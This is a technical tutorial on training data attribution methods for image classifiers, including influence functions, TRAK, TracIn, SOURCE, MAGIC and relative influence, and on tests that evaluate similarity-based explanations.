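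Now take a test value of 2. Its loss is 0.5 when $\theta = 3$ and zero when $\theta = 2$, so removing the 6 lowers it by 0.5. The gradient of the test loss at $\theta = 3$ is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the formula gives a fall of $1 \times 0.75 = 0.75$, which this time is too large. The formula understates how far $\theta$ moves, but it also treats the loss as a straight line, when the loss flattens out as $\theta$ approaches 2. The two errors partly cancel. With the correct movement of $-1$, the straight line would give a fall of 1, which is twice the true value.

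The formula is less accurate for groups. It gives the 3 no influence, because the 3 equals the mean and its gradient is therefore zero. The estimates for 3 and 6 add up to $-0.75$, the same as for 6 alone, but removing both changes the mean by $-1.5$, from 3 to 1.5. Almost every method below has the same weakness, since each scores images one at a time and treats the influence of a group as the sum of those scores. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) adds a correction for interactions between images in a group.

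The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has a hundred trillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang's method needs only the product of the Hessian with a list of numbers $v$, which can be computed without forming the Hessian by moving the weights slightly in the direction $v$ and measuring how the gradient changes. An iterative solver uses such products to find the list $s$ for which $Hs = \nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$. Each training image's score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of its gradient and $s$, divided by $n$. The slow step, solving for $s$, is therefore done once per query image, and each training image needs one gradient.

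The derivation in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached the minimum. Neither assumption holds for a deep network. Many directions are nearly flat, and in a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by 1,000. Where the curvature is negative, the score has the wrong sign. The usual remedy, known as damping, is to add a constant to the curvature in every direction, but the choice of constant affects the ranking. Koh and Liang accept that the theory does not hold for such networks but argue that the scores are still informative. Later retraining experiments have cast some doubt on that claim.

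*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the formula uses only the final weights, so it can't distinguish an image the network saw near the end of training from one it saw only at the start. If engineers train a network on one dataset and then on another, the formula treats the final weights as optimal for the two datasets combined, although the network may have partly forgotten the first.

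### Simplifying the curvature

EK-FAC keeps the influence formula but replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is practical to invert. George and colleagues devised it in 2018 to speed up training, and Grosse and colleagues used it to estimate influence in 2023.

A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs has 250,000 weights, so its part of the Hessian has 62.5 billion entries. For a single image, the gradient for the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is $a_i b_j$, where $a$ is the list of the layer's inputs and $b$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC averages $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ separately over the training images, which gives two 500 by 500 tables. It then approximates the curvature as the Kronecker product of the two, which would be right if $a$ and $b$ varied independently. The tables have half a million entries between them, and inverting each one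 is enough to invert the whole. The "E" refers to an eigenvalue correction, in which the method keeps the directions of curvature from the two tables but measures the amount of curvature along each direction from the actual gradients.

This removes the need for an iterative solve with the full Hessian. The approximate curvature is also never negative, so the sign problem goes away. However, EK-FAC ignores how weights in different layers interact, and it still assumes that training has finished at a minimum.

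Representer points, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoid the difficulty by looking only at the last layer. Recall that a classifier's scores are $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the last embedding. Suppose that training also penalises large weights by adding $\lambda\|W\|^2$ to the average loss. Setting the gradient for $W$ to zero then gives an exact expression for $W$ in terms of the training images. Leaving $b$ aside, the score of the query image for class $c$ is

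$$s_c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{ic}\,\langle h_i, h\rangle, \qquad \alpha_{ic} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i = c] - p_{ic}}{2\lambda n},$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$ for training image $i$. Each training image thus contributes its similarity to the query image, multiplied by how badly the network fits that training image. A typical dog to which the network gives a 99% chance of being a dog gets a weight proportional to 0.01. A cat that someone mislabelled "dog", and to which the network gives only a 30% chance, gets 0.7. It counts for as much as seventy well-learned dogs with the same similarity.

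The method requires only that the last layer has reached a minimum; the earlier layers can be in any state. Most networks don't meet this condition as trained, so the user first refits the last layer with the penalty. The scores take little compute and add up exactly to the existing output, but they don't predict what retraining would do. Deleting the mislabelled cat and retraining would also change the embeddings and all the other $\alpha$s.

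### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network as a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. Statisticians have had an accurate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression since the 1980s, and TRAK applies it to this approximation.

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's log-odds for the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Near the final weights, we can approximate $f$ by a straight line:

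$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\hat\theta) + g(x)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad g(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta).$$

As a function of the weights, this is a logistic regression in which the gradient $g(x)$ plays the part of the input. It is an enormous input, with one number per weight, so TRAK multiplies it by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list $\phi(x)$ of length $k$. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve the products between lists. With $\Phi$ for the table of shortened gradients of all training images, the score of training image $i$ is

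$$\tau_i = (1-p_i)\;\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct class for image $i$. The matrix to invert is now only $k$ by $k$. Images that the network has learned well get small scores, through the factor $1-p_i$, as they did with representer points. Finally, TRAK repeats the calculation for several networks trained separately, averages the results and sets small scores to zero. The averaging drops the pretence that the outcome of one training run is the only possible one.

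The original leave-one-out formula also divides each score by a quantity slightly below 1 to account for the image's own contribution to the curvature. In the example with four numbers, that quantity is $1 - \frac{1}{4}$, and dividing $-0.75$ by it gives $-1$. TRAK omits this division because Park and colleagues found that it made little difference in practice. They report that TRAK predicts the effects of retraining as accurately as the datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues, in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time.

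### What each of TRAK's steps costs in accuracy

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically how much each approximation distorts the scores in two extreme cases, one where the query image is itself the removed training image and one where the two images are unrelated. If the length $B$ of the true weight vector is large, as the paper assumes, the true influence is of order $B^2/n$ for the identical image and at most about $B/n$ for an unrelated one, so an image that matters stands out by a factor of roughly $B$.

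The straight-line approximation produces an error as large as the influence itself in both cases. When Tong and colleagues simulated a problem with three classes, the scores for the identical images were typically 1.6 to 1.8 times too large. The scores for unrelated images also grew, so the gap between the two groups remained. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error, because its contribution relative to the influence shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

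The random projection is more dangerous because it does not shrink all scores equally. Reducing $d$ weights to $k$ numbers multiplies the identical image's score by about $k/d$, but an unrelated image's score shrinks less, by a factor of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. The factor separating them therefore falls from $B$ to $B\sqrt{k/d}$. With $B = 10$, as in the simulation, keeping a quarter of the dimensions halves the separation to 5, and keeping one in a hundred reduces it to 1, which makes an influential image indistinguishable from an unrelated one. In the simulation, the separation fell from 9.1 to 5.1 when $k$ was a quarter of $d$, close to the predicted halving.

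Tong and colleagues also ran a check on CIFAR-10, using a classifier with 1,800 weights. For 100 query images, they computed the true influence of 100 training images and compared rankings.

| Approximation | Query images with the correct top training image | Average overlap of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 74 of 100 | 77% |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 75 of 100 | 77% |
| With projection to 1,350 numbers | 68 of 100 | 58% |
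| With projection to 900 numbers | 44 of 100 | 47% |
| With projection to 450 numbers | 26 of 100 | 34% |
| Guessing at random | 1 of 100 | 10% |

(I calculated the last row from the number of training images.) Even the heaviest projection does much better than guessing at the top of the list. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can distinguish images with a large influence from images with a small one, but that its exact order shouldn't be trusted. This suggests that someone who shows users ten influential images should present them without ranks.

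The theory's implications for deep networks are less clear. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training images, but a deep network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images usually has far more weights than that. The CIFAR-10 check also used a linear classifier rather than a deep network. The classifier worked on 200 random combinations of pixels and labelled only 39% of test images correctly. When a network has millions of weights, a user of TRAK may keep fewer than one number per thousand weights, and the theory does not establish whether the separation survives that reduction. The safest course is to increase $k$ until the top images stop changing.

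### Following the training run

The methods described so far use the finished network. Another approach is to go through the training run and record how each image changed the weights.

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the simplest version. A training step on image $z$ with step size $\eta$ (the learning rate) moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$. This lowers the query loss by about $\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta)$, so if the two gradients point the same way, learning from $z$ helped with $q$. TracIn adds up these products over a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

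$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{c} \eta_c\,\nabla L(q,\theta_c)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_c).$$

This score needs no Hessian and doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. But it no longer estimates the effect of leaving $z$ out, as the four numbers show. Suppose we start from $\theta = 0$ and train on all four with a learning rate of 0.5, so that $\theta$ goes to 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and so on towards 3. We count every step as a checkpoint and give the 6 a quarter of the weight in each. At the first step, the 6 pulls $\theta$ up towards the test value of 2, which adds 1.5 to its score. Once $\theta$ has passed 2, the 6 pulls it away from the test value, so its score falls. After eight steps the total is about zero, and from then on it falls by around 0.375 per step. We can therefore make the 6 look helpful, neutral or as harmful as we like by choosing when to stop counting, although the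 true effect of leaving it out of a completed run never changes.

TracIn goes wrong here because it ignores what later steps do to earlier ones. An image that pushed the weights somewhere in the first minute of training may have no effect on the final network, because the other images pulled the weights back. To account for this, one has to carry each push forward through the rest of the run. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference that leaving out $z$ has made to the weights by step $t$. A later step that does not involve $z$ changes it to

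$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian for that step's images. Researchers call this unrolling. In our example the Hessian is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so every step halves what remains of earlier pushes. Near the end of training, leaving out the 6 adds a push of $-0.375$ at each step, and the total settles at $-0.375\,(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots) = -0.75$. This is exactly what the influence function gave. Unrolling agrees with the influence function when training runs to completion on a well-behaved loss, and it still makes sense when training stops early.

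Unrolling requires the weights from every training step. Training on 50,000 images in batches of 100 takes 500 steps per pass through the data, or 50,000 steps for a hundred passes. For a model with ten million weights, each copy takes up about 40 megabytes, so the full record takes up two terabytes.

SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, reduces this to a handful of checkpoints, six in their experiments. It divides the training run into segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. The pushes in a segment then form a series like the one above, and one can add it up with a formula instead of going through the steps. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps multiplies an image's gradient by about

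$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma},$$

where the influence function would multiply it by $1/\sigma$. Take $\eta K = 100$. For a steep direction with $\sigma = 1$, both factors are 1. For a nearly flat direction with $\sigma = 0.001$, the influence function uses 1,000 and SOURCE uses 95. The smaller factor is more realistic, because the weights cannot travel very far along a gentle slope in a limited number of steps. SOURCE therefore drops the assumption that training has finished, and it can give separate scores for separate stages of training. It still relies on EK-FAC for the curvature, and on the guess that nothing much changes within a segment.

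### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids nearly all of these approximations. A training run is a long calculation that starts with the training images and their weights in the loss and ends with a network, so one can differentiate through all of it, just as ordinary training differentiates through the layers of a network. MAGIC starts with the gradient of the query loss at the end of training and works backwards. At each step, it loads the state of the training run and the batch of images used there, computes how much each image in the batch affected the query loss through that step, and passes the remaining gradient to the previous step. An image's influence is the sum of its contributions over all steps.

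Saving every state would again take terabytes. MAGIC saves a few and recomputes the others as needed, so the number of states in memory grows logarithmically with the number of steps. For 50,000 steps, it holds about 16 states at a time.

The resulting influence function gives the exact rate of change for a tiny change in an image's weight, but not necessarily the exact effect of removing the image. For the four numbers, MAGIC would still give a fall of 0.75, when the true fall is 0.5. This error matters little for one photograph among 50,000, but it grows as one removes larger parts of the dataset.

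MAGIC also has a stricter target than TRAK. Ilyas and Engstrom note that most attribution methods try to predict how a newly trained network would behave on average, across random variation in training. They instead fix the starting weights and the order of the images, and try to predict how this particular network would have turned out. I think theirs is the better target for explaining our cat, since one network labelled it "dog" and ten others trained on the same data might have got it right. The average is more useful for cleaning up a dataset before training the next network, which will start from different random weights.

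Exact scores require smooth training, meaning that a small change in an image's weight changes the influence only a little. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then miss any influence that images had during those steps.

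### When the formula assumes the wrong optimiser

The step-by-step reasoning above assumed plain gradient descent (usually called SGD), in which each step is the gradient times the learning rate. Engineers now train most large networks with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each step therefore changes weights with large gradients and weights with small ones by similar amounts.

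AdamW's rescaling of gradients can reverse a ranking of training images. Take two weights whose gradients typically have sizes 10 and 1, and a query image with gradient $(1, 1)$. Training image A has gradient $(10, 0)$ and training image B has $(0, 2)$. Under plain gradient descent, A scores 10 and B scores 2. AdamW divides the first entry by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, so A scores 1 and B still scores 2. The running averages complicate scoring further, because an image's gradient stays in them and affects steps long after the image was processed.

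Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They trained a small convolutional network with AdamW on about 5,000 MNIST digits, in a single pass of 78 steps. They then repeated the run 200 times, each time leaving a different digit out of its batch and keeping everything else fixed. They used rank correlation to compare the true effects from these runs with the estimates from unrolling. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

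For networks trained with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the formula for plain gradient descent reached a correlation of 0.526, while a version that Deng and colleagues derived to follow AdamW's actual steps reached 0.791. At $10^{-4}$, the correction raised the correlation from 0.122 to 0.511. At $10^{-3}$, it raised the correlation from 0.015 to only 0.090, so even the corrected ranking was close to random. For networks trained by plain gradient descent, the AdamW formula did much worse than the original, so the better formula depends on the optimiser used in training.

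The errors that remain after the correction come mostly from the straight-line approximation. They grow with the learning rate, because larger steps take the weights further from the point where the line touches the curve. They also build up with each training step after an image appears. For images that appeared just before the end of the run, the corrected ranking was nearly perfect at all three learning rates.

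I find these results more discouraging than the headline improvement suggests. An AdamW step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. In 78 steps at $10^{-5}$, no weight can have moved by much more than 0.0008, so the correction works best on a network whose weights have barely changed from their random initial values. In practice, a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ is a common default, and training lasts for thousands of steps. Deng and colleagues ran this comparison for unrolling but not for SOURCE or MAGIC. MAGIC should not suffer from the mismatch, because it can differentiate directly through optimisers like AdamW. TracIn's formula also assumes plain gradient descent, so there is no reason to expect it to avoid the problem.

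Deng and colleagues derived a quantity that estimates the error in each training image's score without retraining, and its correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could compute it alongside the scores and leave out images whose scores are likely to be wrong.

### What each method costs

The methods also differ in what one must have saved from training, and this often settles the choice before accuracy comes into it.

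| Method | What to save from training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Final weights | One iterative solve per query image; one gradient per training image |
| EK-FAC | Final weights | Two tables per layer to build and invert; one gradient per training image |
| Representer points | Final weights | Refitting the last layer; one embedding per training image |
| TRAK | Final weights of several networks | Training those networks; one projected gradient per image for each |
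| TracIn | A few checkpoints and their learning rates | One gradient per training image at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints and the learning rates | Curvature and gradients for each segment |
| Unrolling with the AdamW correction | Gradients and the optimiser's running averages at every step | Three times the memory and computing of the uncorrected version |
| MAGIC | Starting weights, order of the images and all settings | Three to five training runs per query image |

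Ilyas and Engstrom report that, for a single query image on CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC both took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC. But MAGIC has to start again for every query image, while TRAK and EK-FAC do most of their computation once and can then score more images with little extra work. They should therefore become faster overall somewhere between 20 and 100 query images. This makes MAGIC practical for explaining a single misclassification, but not for examining all 10,000 test images.

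Fewer methods work on a network that somebody else trained. If only the final weights and the training images are available, TracIn, SOURCE and MAGIC are impossible. TRAK can run on the one network, but without the averaging across networks that makes its scores stable. The remaining options are the influence function, EK-FAC and representer points, which depend most on the assumption that some or all of the weights have reached a minimum. Engineers who expect to have to explain a classifier later should therefore save a few checkpoints, the learning rates, the random seeds and the order of the images during training. Saving these takes very little effort, and they are often impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

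## Testing retrieved images automatically

Every method described so far ranks the training images, and the rankings often disagree. For our cat, one method might put a tan dog first and another a blurred frog. People can't tell which ranking is better by looking at the pictures, because they will favour the image that looks most like the query, whether or not the network treats the two alike. In a 2021 ICLR paper, Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that a computer can run on thousands of images and that any reasonable similarity-based explanation should pass.

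They applied the tests to 14 relevance metrics. Nine of these come from combining three ways of comparing lists of numbers (Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the dot product) with three lists to compare (the raw pixels, the last embedding, and the embeddings of all layers joined end to end). The other five compare gradients. The two simplest are the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine:

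$$GD(z,q) = \langle \nabla L(q,\hat\theta),\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\rangle, \qquad GC(z,q) = \cos\big(\nabla L(q,\hat\theta),\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big).$$

The loss for the query image uses the network's predicted label. The dot product amounts to TracIn with a single checkpoint, while the cosine ignores the size of the gradients. The last three metrics are the influence function, a variant called relative influence, and the Fisher kernel, which replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, another measure of curvature.

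### The three tests

The model randomization test checks whether a metric depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised it in 2018 for heatmaps. We use the metric to rank the training images for a query image, once with the trained network and once with a copy that has random weights. The rank correlation between the two, averaged over many query images, should be close to zero. A correlation close to 1 means that the metric gives almost the same explanation for a network that has learned nothing. Any metric that compares raw pixels scores exactly 1, since it never uses the network.

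The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training image for each query image has the label that the network predicted. The score is the share of query images that pass. The network labelled our cat "dog", so that query image passes only if its top-ranked training image is labelled "dog".

The identical subclass test requires a new network. We assign each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random to group A or group B, and train the network to output only "A" or "B". Suppose cats, frogs, deer, ships and trucks end up in A. When the network correctly labels a cat "A", the top-ranked training image must be another cat to pass. A frog fails, even though its label is also "A". Hanawa and colleagues score only the query images that the network labels correctly, because the wrong group doesn't contain the image's class.

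### The results

Hanawa and colleagues used two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two text datasets and two datasets of numerical tables. They trained 13 models, seven neural networks and six logistic regressions. For each model they repeated every test ten times, each time training on a new random subset (10% of the training images for CIFAR-10) and drawing 500 test items. The table gives their results for ten of the 14 metrics. The last two columns show the results for one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

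| Metric | Randomization | Class, average | Subclass, average | Class, CIFAR-10 | Subclass, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, Euclidean | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Last layer, Euclidean | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Last layer, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Last layer, dot product | failed | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All layers, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
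| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Fisher kernel | passed | 0.226 | 0.180 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 | 0.99 | 0.43 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine because it has the best average on both class tests and passes the randomization test. The case for it is weaker for image classifiers than these averages suggest. Its average covers all 13 models, while the averages for hidden-layer metrics cover only the seven neural networks, because logistic regressions have no hidden layers. On those seven, gradient cosine averages about 0.72 on the subclass test, slightly below all-layer cosine at 0.74. On CIFAR-10, all-layer cosine was clearly ahead on that test, scoring 0.50 against 0.43 for the small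 network and 0.71 against 0.54 for MobileNetV2, a larger and more accurate network.

All-layer cosine failed the randomization test because of its results on datasets other than CIFAR-10. Its correlation was 0.78 on MNIST, perhaps because the early layers of an untrained network still preserve much of the picture. On CIFAR-10 it was only 0.09 for the small network and 0.02 for MobileNetV2. The passing threshold is also rather loose. Last-layer cosine passed even though its correlation reached 0.60 on one of the tables, which means that much of the ranking was there before training. Anyone working with a single dataset should therefore run the test on that dataset and report the correlation itself.

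Most explanations show several images, and the scores fall when every image has to pass the test. Hanawa and colleagues repeated the tests with the ten top-ranked images. For the small CIFAR-10 network, all ten images chosen by gradient cosine had the predicted label for 92% of query images, but all ten came from the right original class for only 1%. The best original-class result on CIFAR-10 was 16%, for all-layer cosine with MobileNetV2. If a reader asks why a cat received the label "A", the ten images will nearly always include something other than a cat.

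### Why dot products return the same few images

A training image's dot product with the query depends on the length of its gradient as well as the direction. Suppose the gradient of the query loss is $(1, 0)$. Training image A has gradient $(0.9, 0.1)$, which points in almost the same direction. Training image B has gradient $(3, 9)$, which points in a very different direction but is about ten times as long as A's. The dot product is 0.9 for A and 3 for B, so B ranks higher.

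| | Dot product with $(1,0)$ | Cosine with $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Image A, $(0.9, 0.1)$ | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Image B, $(3, 9)$ | 3 | 0.32 |

The dot product ranks B first, while the cosine ranks A first. The dot product of two gradients is at most the product of their lengths, so with this query any image whose gradient is shorter than 3 ranks below B, even if its gradient points in the same direction as the query's. B also ranks first for the query gradient $(0, 1)$, by 9 to 0.1, and for anything in between. A handful of images like B will therefore rank first for very different query images.

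The influence function and the Fisher kernel have the same weakness, because each is a dot product of rescaled gradients. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues found that the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product selected almost only images with very large gradients, even though such images were rare. These tend to be images the network fits badly, such as outliers and mislabelled photographs. An extreme case is the mislabelled cat that counted for as much as seventy ordinary dogs under representer points.

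Dividing by the length alone fixes some of these metrics. For the small CIFAR-10 network, switching from the dot product to the cosine raised the Fisher kernel's class score from 0.20 to 0.93. Euclidean distance between gradients also helped, since an image with a very large gradient is far from nearly everything. But with MobileNetV2, the last-layer dot product scored 1.00 on the class test even without this correction, as one would expect if that network's embeddings all had similar lengths.

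### Relative influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, had already proposed a repair for the influence function. They asked which training image has the most effect on the query loss for a given amount of disturbance to the network as a whole. Write $g_q$ and $g_z$ for the gradients of the loss on the query image and on training image $z$. By the influence-function formula, changing the weight of $z$ in training by $\epsilon$ moves the network's weights by about $|\epsilon|\,\|H^{-1}g_z\|$ and changes the query loss by about $|\epsilon|\,|g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z|$. If the network's weights may move by at most $\delta$, the largest permitted $\epsilon$ is $\delta / \|H^{-1}g_z\|$, and the query loss changes by

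$$\delta \cdot \frac{|g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z|}{\|H^{-1} g_z\|}.$$

Since $\delta$ is the same for every training image, we can drop it and rank the images by the fraction, keeping its sign if we want only images that supported the label. A second version limits the expected change in the losses instead of the weights and divides by $\sqrt{g_z^\top H^{-1} g_z}$, the square root of the image's influence on its own loss. Both versions amount to cosine similarities. In the example above, with a Hessian equal to the identity, both give A a score of 0.99 and B a score of 0.32.

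Barshan and colleagues tested how much this changes the explanations by training a small network on CIFAR-10 and finding the most helpful training image for each of the 10,000 test images. The influence function returned only 2,279 different images, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.43. The two versions of relative influence returned 8,264 and 8,336, with average probabilities of 0.92 and 0.93. The images from relative influence were therefore more specific to each query and more typical of their classes. For a red truck that the network misclassified as a car, relative influence returned red cars of a similar shade and shape.

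Barshan and colleagues also took 100 test digits from MNIST, removed the top-ranked training image for each one, and retrained a logistic regression. Removing the influence function's choice raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 and 0.0086 for the two versions of relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The first three figures are too close together to separate reliably. But removing the influence function's choices moved the model's weights about ten times as far. The influence function was therefore not mistaken in choosing these images, since they did affect the model, including its output for many other digits.

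Barshan and colleagues object that unusual or misclassified examples do not inspire confidence in a model. That justifies hiding them only if the model deserves confidence. If the same fifty mislabelled photographs affect thousands of predictions, an engineer needs to know, and a user who is shown fifty carefully chosen typical photographs instead will trust the network too much. Barshan and colleagues partly agree, suggesting that someone with a suspect dataset may want to see both rankings.

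Relative influence is also less dependable than its average scores imply. On CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues measured its class score at 0.12 for the small network and 0.13 for logistic regression, while random selection would score 0.10. These results are hard to reconcile with the red car examples. The inverse Hessian calculation is a likely cause, because the repaired Fisher kernel scored 0.93 on the same small network, and Barshan and colleagues found that the Fisher matrix and the Hessian usually selected similar images. If so, the plain influence function's low scores on CIFAR-10 may be partly due to the same problem, and anyone using either metric should check that the ranking stays similar when the damping changes.

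*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) aims to keep mislabelled images out of the rankings in another way. It scores a set of training images by how much the uncertainty of the model's prediction for the query image would increase if the set were missing from the training data. For single images, the scores agree with classical influence scores, so the method should help mainly when choosing several images together, where it favours variety.

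### What a pass means

Gradient cosine has an unfair advantage on the class test, because the gradient of an image's loss depends on its label. For a logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that gradient cosine splits into two factors:

$$GC(z,q) = \cos(r_z, r_q)\,\cos(x_z, x_q).$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixels and $r$ is the residual, the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label. Suppose a classifier with the classes dog, cat and truck gives our cat the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With the predicted label "dog", the residual is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. A training dog with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has the residual $(-0.1, 0.05, 0.05)$, and the cosine between the two residuals is 0.98. Two images with the same label never have a negative cosine between their residuals, because the residuals have the same sign in every entry.

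Suppose the training set contains an exact copy of the query photograph, correctly labelled "cat". The copy gets the same probabilities, but its residual is $(0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$, and the cosine with the query's residual is −0.90. The pixels match perfectly, so the second factor is 1 and the score is −0.90. If no pixel value is negative, every dog in the training set scores at least zero and ranks above the copy, even though no image could be more similar to the query.

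This makes sense because training on the copy would push the classifier away from "dog". But it means gradient cosine measures something closer to support for the predicted label than to similarity. Deep networks do not split so neatly into two factors, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals matter a great deal there too. A score of 0.996 on the class test therefore mostly confirms that the metric uses the labels.

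A much cruder rule does even better. It ranks all training images with the predicted label first, in random order, and then all the others, also in random order. The top image always carries the predicted label, so the rule scores 100% on the class test. It should also pass the randomization test, because with ten equal classes, two such rankings have an expected correlation of about 0.27 if the trained and untrained networks predict the same label, and close to zero if they do not. The rule would therefore pass two of the three tests even though it uses only the network's predicted label.

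The subclass test would catch a rule that picks a random image from the query's group. Suppose that group A contains $g$ of the ten classes. A random image from A matches the original class of a query from A with probability $1/g$, and a share $g/10$ of the queries come from A, so group A contributes $1/10$ to the score. Group B contributes the same, so the rule scores 20% however the classes are divided, provided that neither group is empty. With only two labels, the cosine between residuals is always 1 or −1, so the labels help gradient cosine only to distinguish A from B. Hanawa and colleagues confirmed that residuals alone do no better than chance at finding the subclass.

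The subclass score is therefore the more informative of the two, but it needs a baseline. On CIFAR-10, cosine similarity between raw pixels, which doesn't use the network at all, scored about 0.3. Gradient cosine scored 0.43 and 0.54 with the two networks, which is a moderate improvement, while last-layer cosine scored 0.33 and 0.32, hardly better than pixels. The low last-layer scores don't necessarily mean that the metric is faulty. Training a network to output "A" for both cats and frogs does little to separate them in its last embedding, and if the network represents them alike, then a frog is a faithful example of an image it treats as similar to a cat.

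Hanawa and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked whether their networks distinguish the subclasses. They plotted the embeddings of all layers together and found clear clusters for MNIST but only vague ones for CIFAR-10. The plots show that the information exists somewhere in the network, but they don't show that it survives to the last layer. For CIFAR-10, they also pre-trained the networks on all 50,000 training images before training them on the 5,000 images available for retrieval. If the pre-training used the ten original labels, the networks had learned the subclasses explicitly. Whichever labels it used, 45,000 of the images used to train the networks could never appear in an explanation.

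Failing the class tests is even weaker evidence against a method meant to measure influence. Suppose that most cats in the training set are correctly labelled but are white and sit on sofas. The network may learn that cats are white and live indoors, and so mistake our tan cat on grass for a dog. Retraining without the white cats might correct the prediction. They would then be highly influential for the output "dog", yet all of them would fail the identical class test. The influence function's low scores on the class tests are a good reason not to present the images it selects as similar examples, but checking whether it estimates influence accurately requires retraining the network.

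### The case for minimal requirements

Hanawa and colleagues call the tests minimal requirements. They argue that a metric that fails should not be used for similarity-based explanations, but they do not claim that a metric that passes is a good one. They treat the randomization test as a check on faithfulness and the two class tests as checks on plausibility.

The worry that mismatched examples will lead users to ignore a good classifier is based on algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The subclass test extends this worry to explanations that only some users would accept. For example, if a classifier labels a cat as an animal and shows a frog as the explanation, one user may accept it because both have eyes, but another may not. A second cat would satisfy both users.

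The argument covers only correct predictions. If the model calls our cat a dog, the metric passes the class test by retrieving a dog to justify the mistake, and the subclass test excludes wrong predictions. Hanawa and colleagues did not show the retrieved images to users, so it is still a conjecture that a metric that fails these tests would also fail to convince users.

There is a better case for merging the classes at random. A natural grouping, such as animals and vehicles, would favour any metric that suits that grouping. Random groups also have no common feature for the network to learn, so it probably has to recognise cats, frogs and trucks separately, and it is reasonable to expect an explanation to reflect that. The drawback is that the task is unlike most real ones, where the members of a class, such as breeds of dog, have a lot in common.

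### Running the tests

Later researchers have used these tests, usually alongside others. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) applied both class tests to MNIST and to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They point out that the tests measure only how well a method reflects similarity, and they added tests that plant wrong labels or misleading marks in the training data. They also found that comparing gradients can require a lot of storage. MobileNetV2 has 2.2 million weights, so storing one gradient for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 440 gigabytes. For the ResNet-18, Yolcu and colleagues replaced the exact version of their gradient metric with one that uses a random projection, as TRAK does.

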